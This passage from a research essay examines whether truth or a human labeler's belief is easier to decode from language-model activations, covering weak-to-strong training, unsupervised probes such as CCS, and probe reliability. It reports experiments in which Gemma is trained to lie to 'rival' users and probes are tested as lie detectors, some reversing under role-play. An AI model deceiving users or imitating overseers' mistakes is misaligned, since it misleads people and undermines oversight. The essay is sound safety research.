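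They doubted that the trend would continue, because training on human text rewards predicting people's mistakes more than it rewards predicting a small model's mistakes. Imitating a human labeler could therefore become easier with scale, even though imitating a weak model became harder.

The timing of the mistakes also suggests that ease of decoding affects what a student learns. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzed a simplified version in which a small nonlinear image network learns from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, and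 further training could then make it worse. If truth is easier to decode than the supervisor's errors, a learner should pick up truth first. Students quickly picked up errors that depend on the length of the question, which are easy to decode.

### Using description length to predict what a model relies on

Unlike these experiments, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured in bits how hard features are to decode, though its features were patterns in text rather than truth and belief. In each task, a *target* feature always determines the label, and a *spurious* feature usually accompanies it. Most training examples have both features or neither, so either one predicts the label. The remaining examples have only the spurious feature, and they are the only evidence that it doesn't determine the label. The experiments varied the share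 of these examples from 0% to 50%.

The simplest tasks used sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and there were four target features. Lovering and colleagues calculated an online codelength for each feature on 200,000 sequences:

| Target feature | Target, kilobits | Spurious feature, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
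| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| It has a repeated number anywhere | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| Its first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.37 |

(The last two targets took more than the 200 kilobits of a uniform code because networks trained on the early blocks were badly overconfident.)

When the target was as easy to extract as the spurious feature, the network stopped making mistakes once 0.1% of the training examples separated the two. But it kept relying on the number 2 when the target was that the first and last numbers match, even if a large share of the examples contradicted this rule. The network could detect every target feature when there was no easier alternative. The codelength ratios jump from about 1 to about 0.002, so these tasks can't show what happens when one answer's codelength is, say, 30% longer than the other's.

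The experiments on English sentences cover more intermediate cases. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features for the task of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of separating examples that gave nearly perfect performance. They then correlated this share with the ratio of the spurious feature's codelength to the target's, which is high when the target is relatively easy to decode.

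The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to decode relative to the other feature, the less evidence a model needed before it relied on the target. When the target was the easier of the two, models often relied on it even though the training data did not favor it. The ratio usually predicted behavior better than either codelength alone, which supports comparing truth and belief on the same questions instead of judging each separately.

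This result is limited evidence about probes for two reasons. First, Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network when they calculated codelengths, so they measured how quickly the model could learn each feature. Codelengths from frozen activations might predict fine-tuning less well. Second, the result is a correlation across feature pairs, because nobody made a feature easier to learn and then tested whether the model would use it. Lovering and colleagues suggest doing this by first training the model on a related task.

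In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when a target feature was present and negatively when it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. Without any separating examples in training, the model again tended to rely on the feature that was easier to extract. In three tasks with targets that were progressively harder to extract, separating examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training examples before the spurious feature stopped misleading the model.

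Even then, the model didn't always adopt the target feature. On prompts with the target feature but not the spurious one, more evidence helped in some tasks but not in others, possibly because the model had learned a separate response to each kind of prompt it had seen. Similarly, a learner that has stopped imitating a labeler may still not be reporting the truth. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs where training failed and tested only one pair of features at a time.

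### How often truth and belief have to differ

When this design is applied to a labeler's answers, the labeler's belief is the target because it always predicts the label, and truth is the spurious feature because it predicts the label only when the labeler is right. Each predictable mistake is therefore evidence that the labels follow the labeler's belief rather than the truth.

If truth and belief are equally easy to decode, very little of this evidence might make a model switch to reporting belief. In the number task, 0.1% of 200,000 examples was 200 sequences. A labeler with a predictable misconception that affects 1% of 20,000 questions would provide just as many. If truth is much easier to decode, a model might keep reporting it despite far more of these mistakes, just as networks kept relying on the number 2. Any report of a measured difference in decoding difficulty therefore needs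 to include the size of the disagreement set in the training data.

The comparison is only approximate. The separating examples in these experiments were all of one kind, with the spurious feature and without the target, but labelers make two kinds of mistakes, rejecting true statements and accepting false ones.

### What a learner finds without any labels

When there are no labels, agreement with them can't influence the outcome. Unsupervised probes such as CCS therefore seem like a good way to find out which answer a learner prefers by default. For the two texts of a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$, CCS minimizes

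$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires them to be confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both. If $h$ is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss. The loss doesn't favor truth over a person's opinion, so which one the probe learns depends only on the inductive bias.

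Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, the unsupervised probes usually recovered the correct classification. The researchers then described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. CCS, principal component analysis and a clustering method all switched from predicting the review's sentiment to predicting Alice's opinion. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

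The probes may have found whether the attached answer repeats the word Alice used, rather than a representation of what she believes. Her opinion is the same in both texts of a contrast pair, so it should cancel when a method subtracts one activation vector from the other. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model may instead represent whether the answer repeats her word, which is an exclusive-or of her word and the attached answer. The answer repeats her word in only one text of each pair, and her opinion determines which one, so this signal survives the subtraction.

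Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, describe this mechanism in general terms and use it to build a partial fix. They group the pairs by their average activations, which reflect distracting features shared by both texts, and then normalize each group separately. When random words at the end of film reviews misled the probes on Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. They acknowledge that the fix doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from its knowledge of someone else's beliefs.

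An experiment in which the prompt doesn't state the opinion comes closer to the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to identify the topic of a text, after examples in which Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The model had to infer what she would say about the next text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted Alice's wrong answer on company texts. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct one. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS was highly accurate. So there is good evidence that these methods pick up an opinion written in the prompt, but much less evidence that they pick up one the model has to infer.

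*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods, including a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. On public statements by politicians and others, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On math problems, they did worse when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Combining several probes, or mixing labeled easy questions with unlabeled hard ones, helped only sometimes.

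Unsupervised methods favor features that are prominent in the activations, which aren't necessarily those with a short codelength. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with pairs of poems. The researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which poem was better. Their method, which searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another, did no better than guessing. With a few labeled examples, a probe on the poems' words could learn the rule easily, since applying it only requires a text search for "sun". Without labels, the method had no information that the sun mattered. A labeler's belief can similarly be easy to decode and still play no role until training data rewards it.

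### Which errors students inherit

Newer theory describes more exactly how a supervisor's errors pass to a student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by linear regression on fixed features. Write a supervisor's answers as $f + e$, where $f$ is the truth and $e$ is the error. In the simplest case, the student keeps the part of $e$ that it can represent as a combination of its features, and discards the rest. It loses the part of $f$ that it can't represent in the same way. The student is therefore more accurate than its supervisor exactly when

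$$\|e_{\text{discarded}}\|^2 > \|f_{\text{discarded}}\|^2$$

where the squared lengths are average squared errors. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. What differs is whether the largest errors lie within the student's features.

That version treats an error as either representable or not, but the theory also covers ridge regression, which makes the division gradual by adding a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If the activations have variance $v$ along some direction, the student learns a share $v/(v+\lambda)$ of whatever the labels contain along it. With $\lambda = 1$, it learns 80% where the variance is 4 and 20% where the variance is 0.25. The same holds for truth and error, so the student mostly learns the answer with the larger signal. For linear students, the relationship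 between how easily an answer can be decoded and how much of it is learned can therefore nearly be calculated, but this isn't true of fine-tuned networks, whose features change during training.

Li and Cai also prove that you can't always determine from unlabeled data whether a student will beat its supervisor. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels. In one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Predicting what a learner will inherit therefore requires some correct labels, however well you can predict the labeler.

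In real language models, the overlap between the student's and the supervisor's mistakes before training helps predict how much the student will gain. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. One explanation is that a student needs to learn almost nothing to imitate a mistake it was already inclined to make. But shared mistakes also leave less hidden knowledge to recover, which could produce the same correlation even if all mistakes were equally easy to imitate.

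Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have got right. Students trained on weak labels answered 71.9% of them correctly. Each question had two choices, so the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer to the other 28.1%.

The share of a teacher's errors that a student copies can depend heavily on the training method. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) trained speech recognition models on transcripts that contained a teacher's errors. Students trained to reproduce the transcripts copied nearly 100% of the wrong words. Other students were trained with reinforcement learning, which sampled several transcripts from the student and rewarded those that best matched the teacher's. These students copied 68% of the wrong words when the teacher's transcript had one error, and only 27% when it had 11 or more.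 They rarely produced the teacher's particular errors when sampling, so training rarely rewarded those errors. Reinforcement learning didn't help students that had first been trained to reproduce the same transcripts, because they had already learned to produce the errors.

This protection would probably be weaker against a human labeler's misconceptions. Common misconceptions appear many times in a language model's training data, and the model can easily produce them, so they would often be sampled and rewarded.

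*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for why students don't learn all of a teacher's errors: greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping. It adds the number of examples the teacher labels. Developers choose all of these, so two teams could start from the same model and get different results, even though truth would be as hard to decode for one team as for the other, and so would predicted human belief.

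### How far cost predicts learning

Relative codelength is the best predictor tested so far of which of two answers a model will learn when both fit the training labels equally well. The evidence comes from grammatical and other textual features in models that are now old and small, and the correlations leave many exceptions. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, the outcome also depends on how many there are and how the model is trained. If truth has a shorter codelength than predicted human belief, that is a reason to expect that it would take more mistakes to make the model imitate the labeler, but existing results don't give a usable estimate of how many.

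How easily a feature can be decoded also changes during training. Burns and colleagues fitted linear probes with correct labels to several language tasks and got an average accuracy of 72%. After they fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels, new probes reached 78%, close to the 82% they got by fine-tuning on correct labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the truth easier to decode. The same can happen to a feature that a model is being trained not to use. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength to study models trained to ignore shortcuts, such as the presence of a negation, and found that the shortcuts had become easier to decode from the models' activations. Codelengths measured before training are therefore better for predicting what a learner will do, while those measured afterward are better for describing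 the trained model.

Quirky datasets would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure codelengths for truth and for Bob's answers in a model that has never seen his name, then fine-tune copies of it on his answers, with 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the questions drawn from the disagreement set. The copies' answers to new questions from that set would show whether each had learned to give the true answer or Bob's. Bob's 12 rules differ widely in how easy they are to decode, so the results would also show how many of his mistakes the training data must include to overcome a given difference in codelength.

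## Mistakes in interpreting a difference in cost

Suppose an experiment finds that decoding truth takes 0.3 bits per label and decoding a labeler's belief takes 0.5. Even if both numbers are right, it can be wrong to draw obvious conclusions from them, such as that the model uses the truth or that a larger model would show the same gap. The most basic problem is that a probe may have learned something other than what its labels stand for.

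### When two labels agree on all the training data

If truth and the labeler's belief agree on every training question, their labels are identical, so the probe, the learning curve and the codelength are also the same for both, whatever the model represents. Dylan Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates its consequences with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

Each prompt in the game states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model had to answer in a two-letter code that changed with every prompt, so no letter always stood for the same value. After training, it gave a false answer in every evaluation trial with a rival.

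On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer that the game prescribes. A linear probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 AUROC for truth on new rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the truth was hidden or no longer represented.

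The first score has another interpretation, which follows from the labels alone. Training a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe on ally trials gives the same weights, because the labels are the same, so both probes give an activation vector $h$ the same score $s(h)$. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. Let $h_1$ and $h_0$ come from random rival trials where the true bit is 1 and 0. Counting ties as half,

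$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = \Pr[s(h_1) > s(h_0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(h_1) = s(h_0)]$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = \Pr[s(h_0) > s(h_1)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(h_1) = s(h_0)]$$

One score must be higher than the other or the two must tie, so the probabilities add up to 1, and

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

A score of 0.006 for truth is therefore a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. We can't tell from the ally trials whether the probe has learned truth or the prescribed answer, and which one it learns varies by model and layer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in Gemma, the ally-trained probe tracked truth at layer 16 and reversed only in later layers.

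The probe trained on both kinds of trial can't be a reversed copy of the ally-trained one, because the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.53 at the final layer, and a reversed copy would have a similarity of −1. It also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because truth is the exclusive-or of those two, which a linear probe can't compute from them.

The mixed training set had 700 examples and the ally set about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The extra data may therefore explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the two labels would still have been identical with more ally examples, but the experiment can't measure how much it contributed. The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may be decoding a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out.

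Mixed-context training requires correct labels for cases where the true answer differs from the predicted human answer. Researchers comparing codelengths can construct such cases, but developers who want to elicit knowledge that no person has can't.

Partial aliasing also distorts codelengths. A labeler who is wrong on 1% of 1,600 questions provides only 16 belief labels that differ from the truth, and a probe trained on them may learn truth instead of belief. If the probe gives the true answer a probability of 0.99, each of those 16 labels takes 6.6 bits, which makes the belief code about 106 bits longer than the truth code. The same gap could appear even if the model represented the labeler's belief along a clean direction, because 16 examples may be too few to find it.

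Removing one alias of truth from the training data may leave others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using questions with no preceding conversation. When the prompt announced "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. They then added opposite-day prompts with correct labels to the training data, so factuality and expected behavior no longer matched.

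The new probe's ranking still flipped later for questions about chakras, in a conversation where the model seemed to be preaching about them, though it ranked generic science answers much as before. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores shifted back and forth depending on which side was being played. The new training data had separated factuality from one instruction to answer falsely, but evidently not from every role a model can play.

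### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers may compare codelengths across prompts or across checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). Each codelength comes from newly trained probes, so a difference can come from the activations or from what the probes happened to learn.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained on one wording and then frozen, gave AUROCs for truth on rival trials between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14, which suggests that the wordings don't reverse the model's representation of truth. Training a new ally-only probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, and the low values could be mistaken for such a reversal. On the wording with the largest gap between the two probes, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect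 on held-out ally trials.

The retrained probes also differed when the model's behavior was similar. Under two of the wordings, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A codelength for ally trials would not have shown any of this, because a probe can predict the labels there perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing. Codelengths measure how easily a learner can find *some* decoder for the labels on a given prompt. If truth takes 300 bits under each of two prompts, the two decoders may be completely different.

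To check whether the same decoder works under both prompts, you can train a probe on the first prompt, freeze it, and calculate its log loss on the second. Comparing this with an ordinary online code for the second prompt separates several cases:

| Frozen probe's loss | Retrained probe's code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | The same decoder works under both prompts. |
| High | Short | The information is still easy to decode, but its direction or scale has changed. |
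| Low | Long | A good decoder exists, but training had trouble finding it. |
| High | Long | This kind of probe has more trouble decoding the information under the second prompt. |

Log loss can make a frozen probe look worse than it is. Suppose its scores, before $\sigma$ converts them to probabilities, are 4 for true statements and −4 for false ones. If a new prompt adds 6 to every score, the probe still ranks the statements perfectly. But false statements now score 2 and take about 3.1 bits each, so the average is about 1.5 bits per label, which is worse than guessing. When Sturgeon and colleagues moved their truth probe from plain text to chat, they attributed the difference to such an offset and compared gaps between scores instead of absolute values. For codelengths, it makes sense to refit the probe's offset and scale on a few labels while keeping its direction frozen.

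Freezing a probe is particularly useful for following a change over time. *Social Priors* (2026) fits one truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B and applies it to versions fine-tuned on descriptions of different worlds. *Not One Belief* (2026) trains a probe on a model's first answer and follows the probe's output after the user replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, that output moved with whichever answer the model kept. A new probe trained for each turn could have adapted to the change and hidden it.

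But a frozen probe isn't always the better measure, because it can miss information that a new probe can decode. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both ally and rival trials to a harder version of the game, where the model has to infer the bit. They scored as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

### From decodable to used

A short codelength for truth doesn't show that the model relies on the truth to produce its answers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. You could forecast prices accurately by reversing his tips, but your forecasts wouldn't be his opinions, and he would keep investing by his own. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate predictions from activations that the model uses differently or ignores.

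Whether the model uses the information may not matter much for eliciting latent knowledge. A reporter attached to the model can read the information either way, so its task is still as hard as decoding that information. Use matters if someone claims that the model bases its answers on the truth, or expects further training to preserve the information because the model relies on it.

The usual test is to push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change, as in the experiments on quirky models. If they don't change, the reason may just be that a good direction for reading is a poor one for pushing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using

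$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. When $\lambda$ is large, $w_\lambda$ is simply the difference in means. When $\lambda$ is small, it avoids directions along which activations vary a lot within a class.

For example, suppose the activations for true and false statements differ on average by 1 along each of two uncorrelated directions, and the variance within each class is 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The best probe gives the second direction only a ninth the weight of the first, because it is noisier. But turning a typical false activation into a typical true one requires moving it the same distance along both.

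Sadeghi and Becker compared pushes that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing. This held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept they tried.

Jayabahu's steering experiments show how misleading it could be to test only one direction. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive rivals, steering along the mixed-context probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on rival trials where the bit was 1. Steering along the ally-only direction moved it between 16% and 93%, although that probe detected truth less well. Even this large effect doesn't prove that the model uses the truth, because each push was the same on every trial and may just have made the model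 favor one answer.

Deleting a direction may not remove the information it encodes. When Jayabahu removed the truth direction, the model's behavior stayed the same, but a new probe could still decode the bit perfectly.

A better test would use pairs of questions that differ in truth but not in what the labeler believes. Experimenters would swap only the candidate truth component between the questions in each pair and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. A second set of pairs, differing in belief but not in truth, would show whether the same component also carries the labeler's belief. If experimenters delete a component instead of swapping it, they should train a new probe to confirm that the information is gone before interpreting unchanged behavior.

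### From truth to something that resembles it

People can label a statement as true only if its truth is fairly well settled. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that on such statements, truth nearly coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or acceptable to the scientific community. Their list also includes "commonly believed" and "believed by person X", so a supposed truth probe may be measuring human belief. In that case, comparing truth with a labeler's belief actually compares two kinds of belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

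Another possibility is that a probe for truth mainly detects plausibility, meaning how likely a statement is to appear in text. The codelength for truth would then be mostly the codelength for plausibility, and it could be short even if the model represented truth in a complicated way.

The best evidence against these explanations is that truth probes often work on material very different from their training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only a statement's wording. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, which is about chance. The published probes for models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97. Wording can't explain the probes' scores, and a narrow cue about numbers seems unlikely to.

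In the same comparison, probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another failed on statements that one number is smaller than another. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07 on these, and the 70-billion-parameter model's scored 0.55. Adding examples of one kind of failure to the training data doesn't always help. When Levinstein and Herrmann included negated statements about companies, accuracy on negated scientific facts was still only 53% to 60%.

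Even successful transfer doesn't establish that a probe tracks truth, because a correlate of truth can transfer too. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer math and film questions, then asked each model whether it believed its answers were correct. The interesting cases are those where a model confidently rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one.

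Lu computed the difference in average activations between correct and wrong answers in one subject, then tested it as a probe on conflicts in the other, where the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for self-judgment. Correctness is the opposite label on conflicts, so the same probes scored only 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness. Models usually endorse their correct answers, so the difference also reflected endorsement, and that part seems to have carried over to the other subject.

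These conflicts are a selected set of confident cases, and another probe, linear or nonlinear, might do better. The result may also be less worrying for eliciting latent knowledge than for detecting errors. A direct translator should report what the model has worked out, which may be closer to the model's own judgment than to the correct answer. But Lu measured this judgment by asking the model, and its reply could be a prediction of what a person would say.

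Separating truth from plausibility requires statements that vary in both. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained grammaticality probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. Accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point on average, so the probes were not mainly detecting plausibility. Researchers could test a truth probe the same way, using surprising facts and believable falsehoods.

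*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) provides another test by including statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for judging. Ordinary truth probes often confidently classify such statements as true or false. A probe that detects familiarity would tend to score them even lower than false statements about real cities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal in the activations for these statements, distinct from both true and false, so a yes-or-no probe may be giving two different things the same label.

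Conditioning the codelengths on people's plausibility ratings can measure this confound in bits. If encoding the truth labels takes 510 bits given the ratings alone and 500 bits given both the ratings and the activations, the activations contribute only 10 bits beyond plausibility.

### Whether truth probes measure a model's beliefs

Researchers sometimes say that a truth probe reads what a model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling a representation belief-like.

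*Accuracy* means the representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* means it is consistent under logic and paraphrase, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". *Uniformity* means the same decoding method works across subjects. *Use* means the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

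A short codelength for truth is direct evidence only of accuracy. Coherence doesn't distinguish truth from predicted human belief well, because a sensible person's beliefs are also mostly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as an example of a property other than truth that could pass. Accuracy has a similar weakness unless the test includes enough questions that people get wrong.

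Uniformity across topics is easier to express in bits. Suppose that truth labels for medical questions take 400 bits with a new probe but 150 with one already trained on geography questions. This 250-bit reduction shows that much of the decoder carries over. If the reduction is close to zero for the labeler's beliefs in the same test, the model may represent truth in a shared format and the labeler's misconceptions separately by topic.

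Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a probe's score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak. The reversals during conversations also cast doubt on whether there is a stable belief to find. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations may reflect the role a model is playing rather than a change in what it believes. Scores barely moved after clearly fictional stories. This fits their view because the model was telling the stories, not playing a role in them.

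We can compare how many bits it takes to decode each set of answers without settling any of this. "Correct answers took fewer bits to decode than this labeler's answers" is a meaningful result even if the model has no beliefs. The objections apply when someone restates the result as "the model's real beliefs are easier to read than its predictions of ours".

### From cheap decoding to cheap computation

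A codelength can leave out much of the computation needed to produce a bit, as Jayabahu's harder version of the game shows. In that version, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 when the prompt stated the bit. When the model had to infer it, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two bits therefore look equally easy to decode at layer 24, although the model needed much more processing to work out the inferred one.

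To check whether the ingredients became decodable only in later layers, Jayabahu trained probes for which queue was longer and whether the rule specified the longer or the shorter one. Both probes scored 1.000 at layers 8 and 16, where the probe for the bit was still at chance. So the model represented both ingredients well before it combined them in a form that a linear probe could decode.

The two conditions used differently trained versions of Gemma, so the size of the difference in layers may not be due only to the task. A layer number is also a crude measure of computation, because it counts the steps before the answer but not how much computation each step involves or how much of that computation was used for this answer.

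The best reason to ignore the computation behind the activations is that the model has already done it. If a developer attaches a reporter to a model that runs in full anyway, the only addition is the reporter, so its codelength is the relevant measure. Codelength is not enough when the reporter's penalty includes the computation behind the activations it reads, as in the proposal where a reporter could stop at the rigged camera. An answer that is easy to decode at layer 24 might then receive a larger penalty than one that is slightly harder to decode at layer 8, because reaching layer 24 takes more computation.

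You can compare truth and belief on both codelength and depth by measuring their codelengths at every layer and plotting them on the same graph. If truth has the shorter code from the first layer where either is decodable, it ranks ahead on both measures. If belief becomes decodable ten layers earlier but never gets as short a code as truth eventually does, the ranking depends on how the penalty weights layers relative to bits.

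### From small models and simple errors to stronger models and people

Most of the available evidence comes from open models far weaker than the best current ones, and from labelers whose mistakes follow a short rule. There are reasons to expect scale to change how easily truth and predicted human belief can be decoded, but some of these reasons conflict.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that truth may become easier to decode as models improve. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversals during conversations were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion. A larger model's truth direction may therefore be clearer in any one context but less stable across contexts. Better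 models may also predict people more accurately, which could shorten the code for belief. The theoretical argument that translation becomes harder applies to models whose concepts go well beyond human ones, and current experiments may not include such models.

It is reasonable to argue that extrapolation has to start with small models, and that a trend is more informative than a single result. The trend has to be in the *difference* between the codelengths for truth and predicted human belief, since both could fall while their order reversed. Researchers could measure both codelengths in five or six sizes of one model family, predict the difference for the largest size from the others, and check the prediction. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the trend for a much stronger model.

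Extrapolating to real people is harder than extrapolating to larger models. A person's errors depend on fatigue, wording and half-remembered facts as well as stable misconceptions, and different people make different errors. A model that uses a dedicated circuit for one fixed rule may handle such varied errors in some other way. Simple rules can also be easy to decode for reasons unrelated to representing a person.

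Researchers also can't collect a disagreement set for errors that everyone makes, because truth labels come from people. The closest substitute is to get truth labels from experts and belief labels from less informed people, on questions where the experts are confident. Researchers could then train on some people and misconceptions and test on others. If the order of the two codelengths holds for new people and new misconceptions, it is more likely to hold for the labelers a developer employs. This experiment would not show whether the order holds on questions that the experts also get wrong.

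### A checklist for a reported difference

1. How many questions have different truth and belief labels? If there are only a few dozen, the belief probe may have learned truth, and the difference in codelength may mostly be the penalty for that.
2. Does the training data contain all four combinations of true or false and believed or disbelieved, with similar numbers of each?
3. Did both probes use the same prompts, token position, layer and number of examples, and did the researchers spend equal effort on tuning them?
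4. How much shorter are the codes than those from wording alone, from input embeddings, and from the model before any fine-tuning on the labeler?
5. Does the order of the two costs survive a change of layer, probe size, code and activation scaling? A ranking that depends on one of these choices should be reported with that choice attached.
6. Do the error bars cover new samples of questions and, for human labelers, new people?
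7. If the comparison spans several prompts or checkpoints, do the results include a frozen probe as well as retrained ones?
8. How does the truth probe score surprising facts, believable falsehoods and statements about invented things?
9. Did the prompt mention the labeler?
10. If the conclusion is that the model *uses* the information, did an intervention change the right answers, and did the researchers check that it changed or removed what they intended?
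11. Which model sizes and which kinds of labeler did the experiment cover, and does the conclusion go beyond them?
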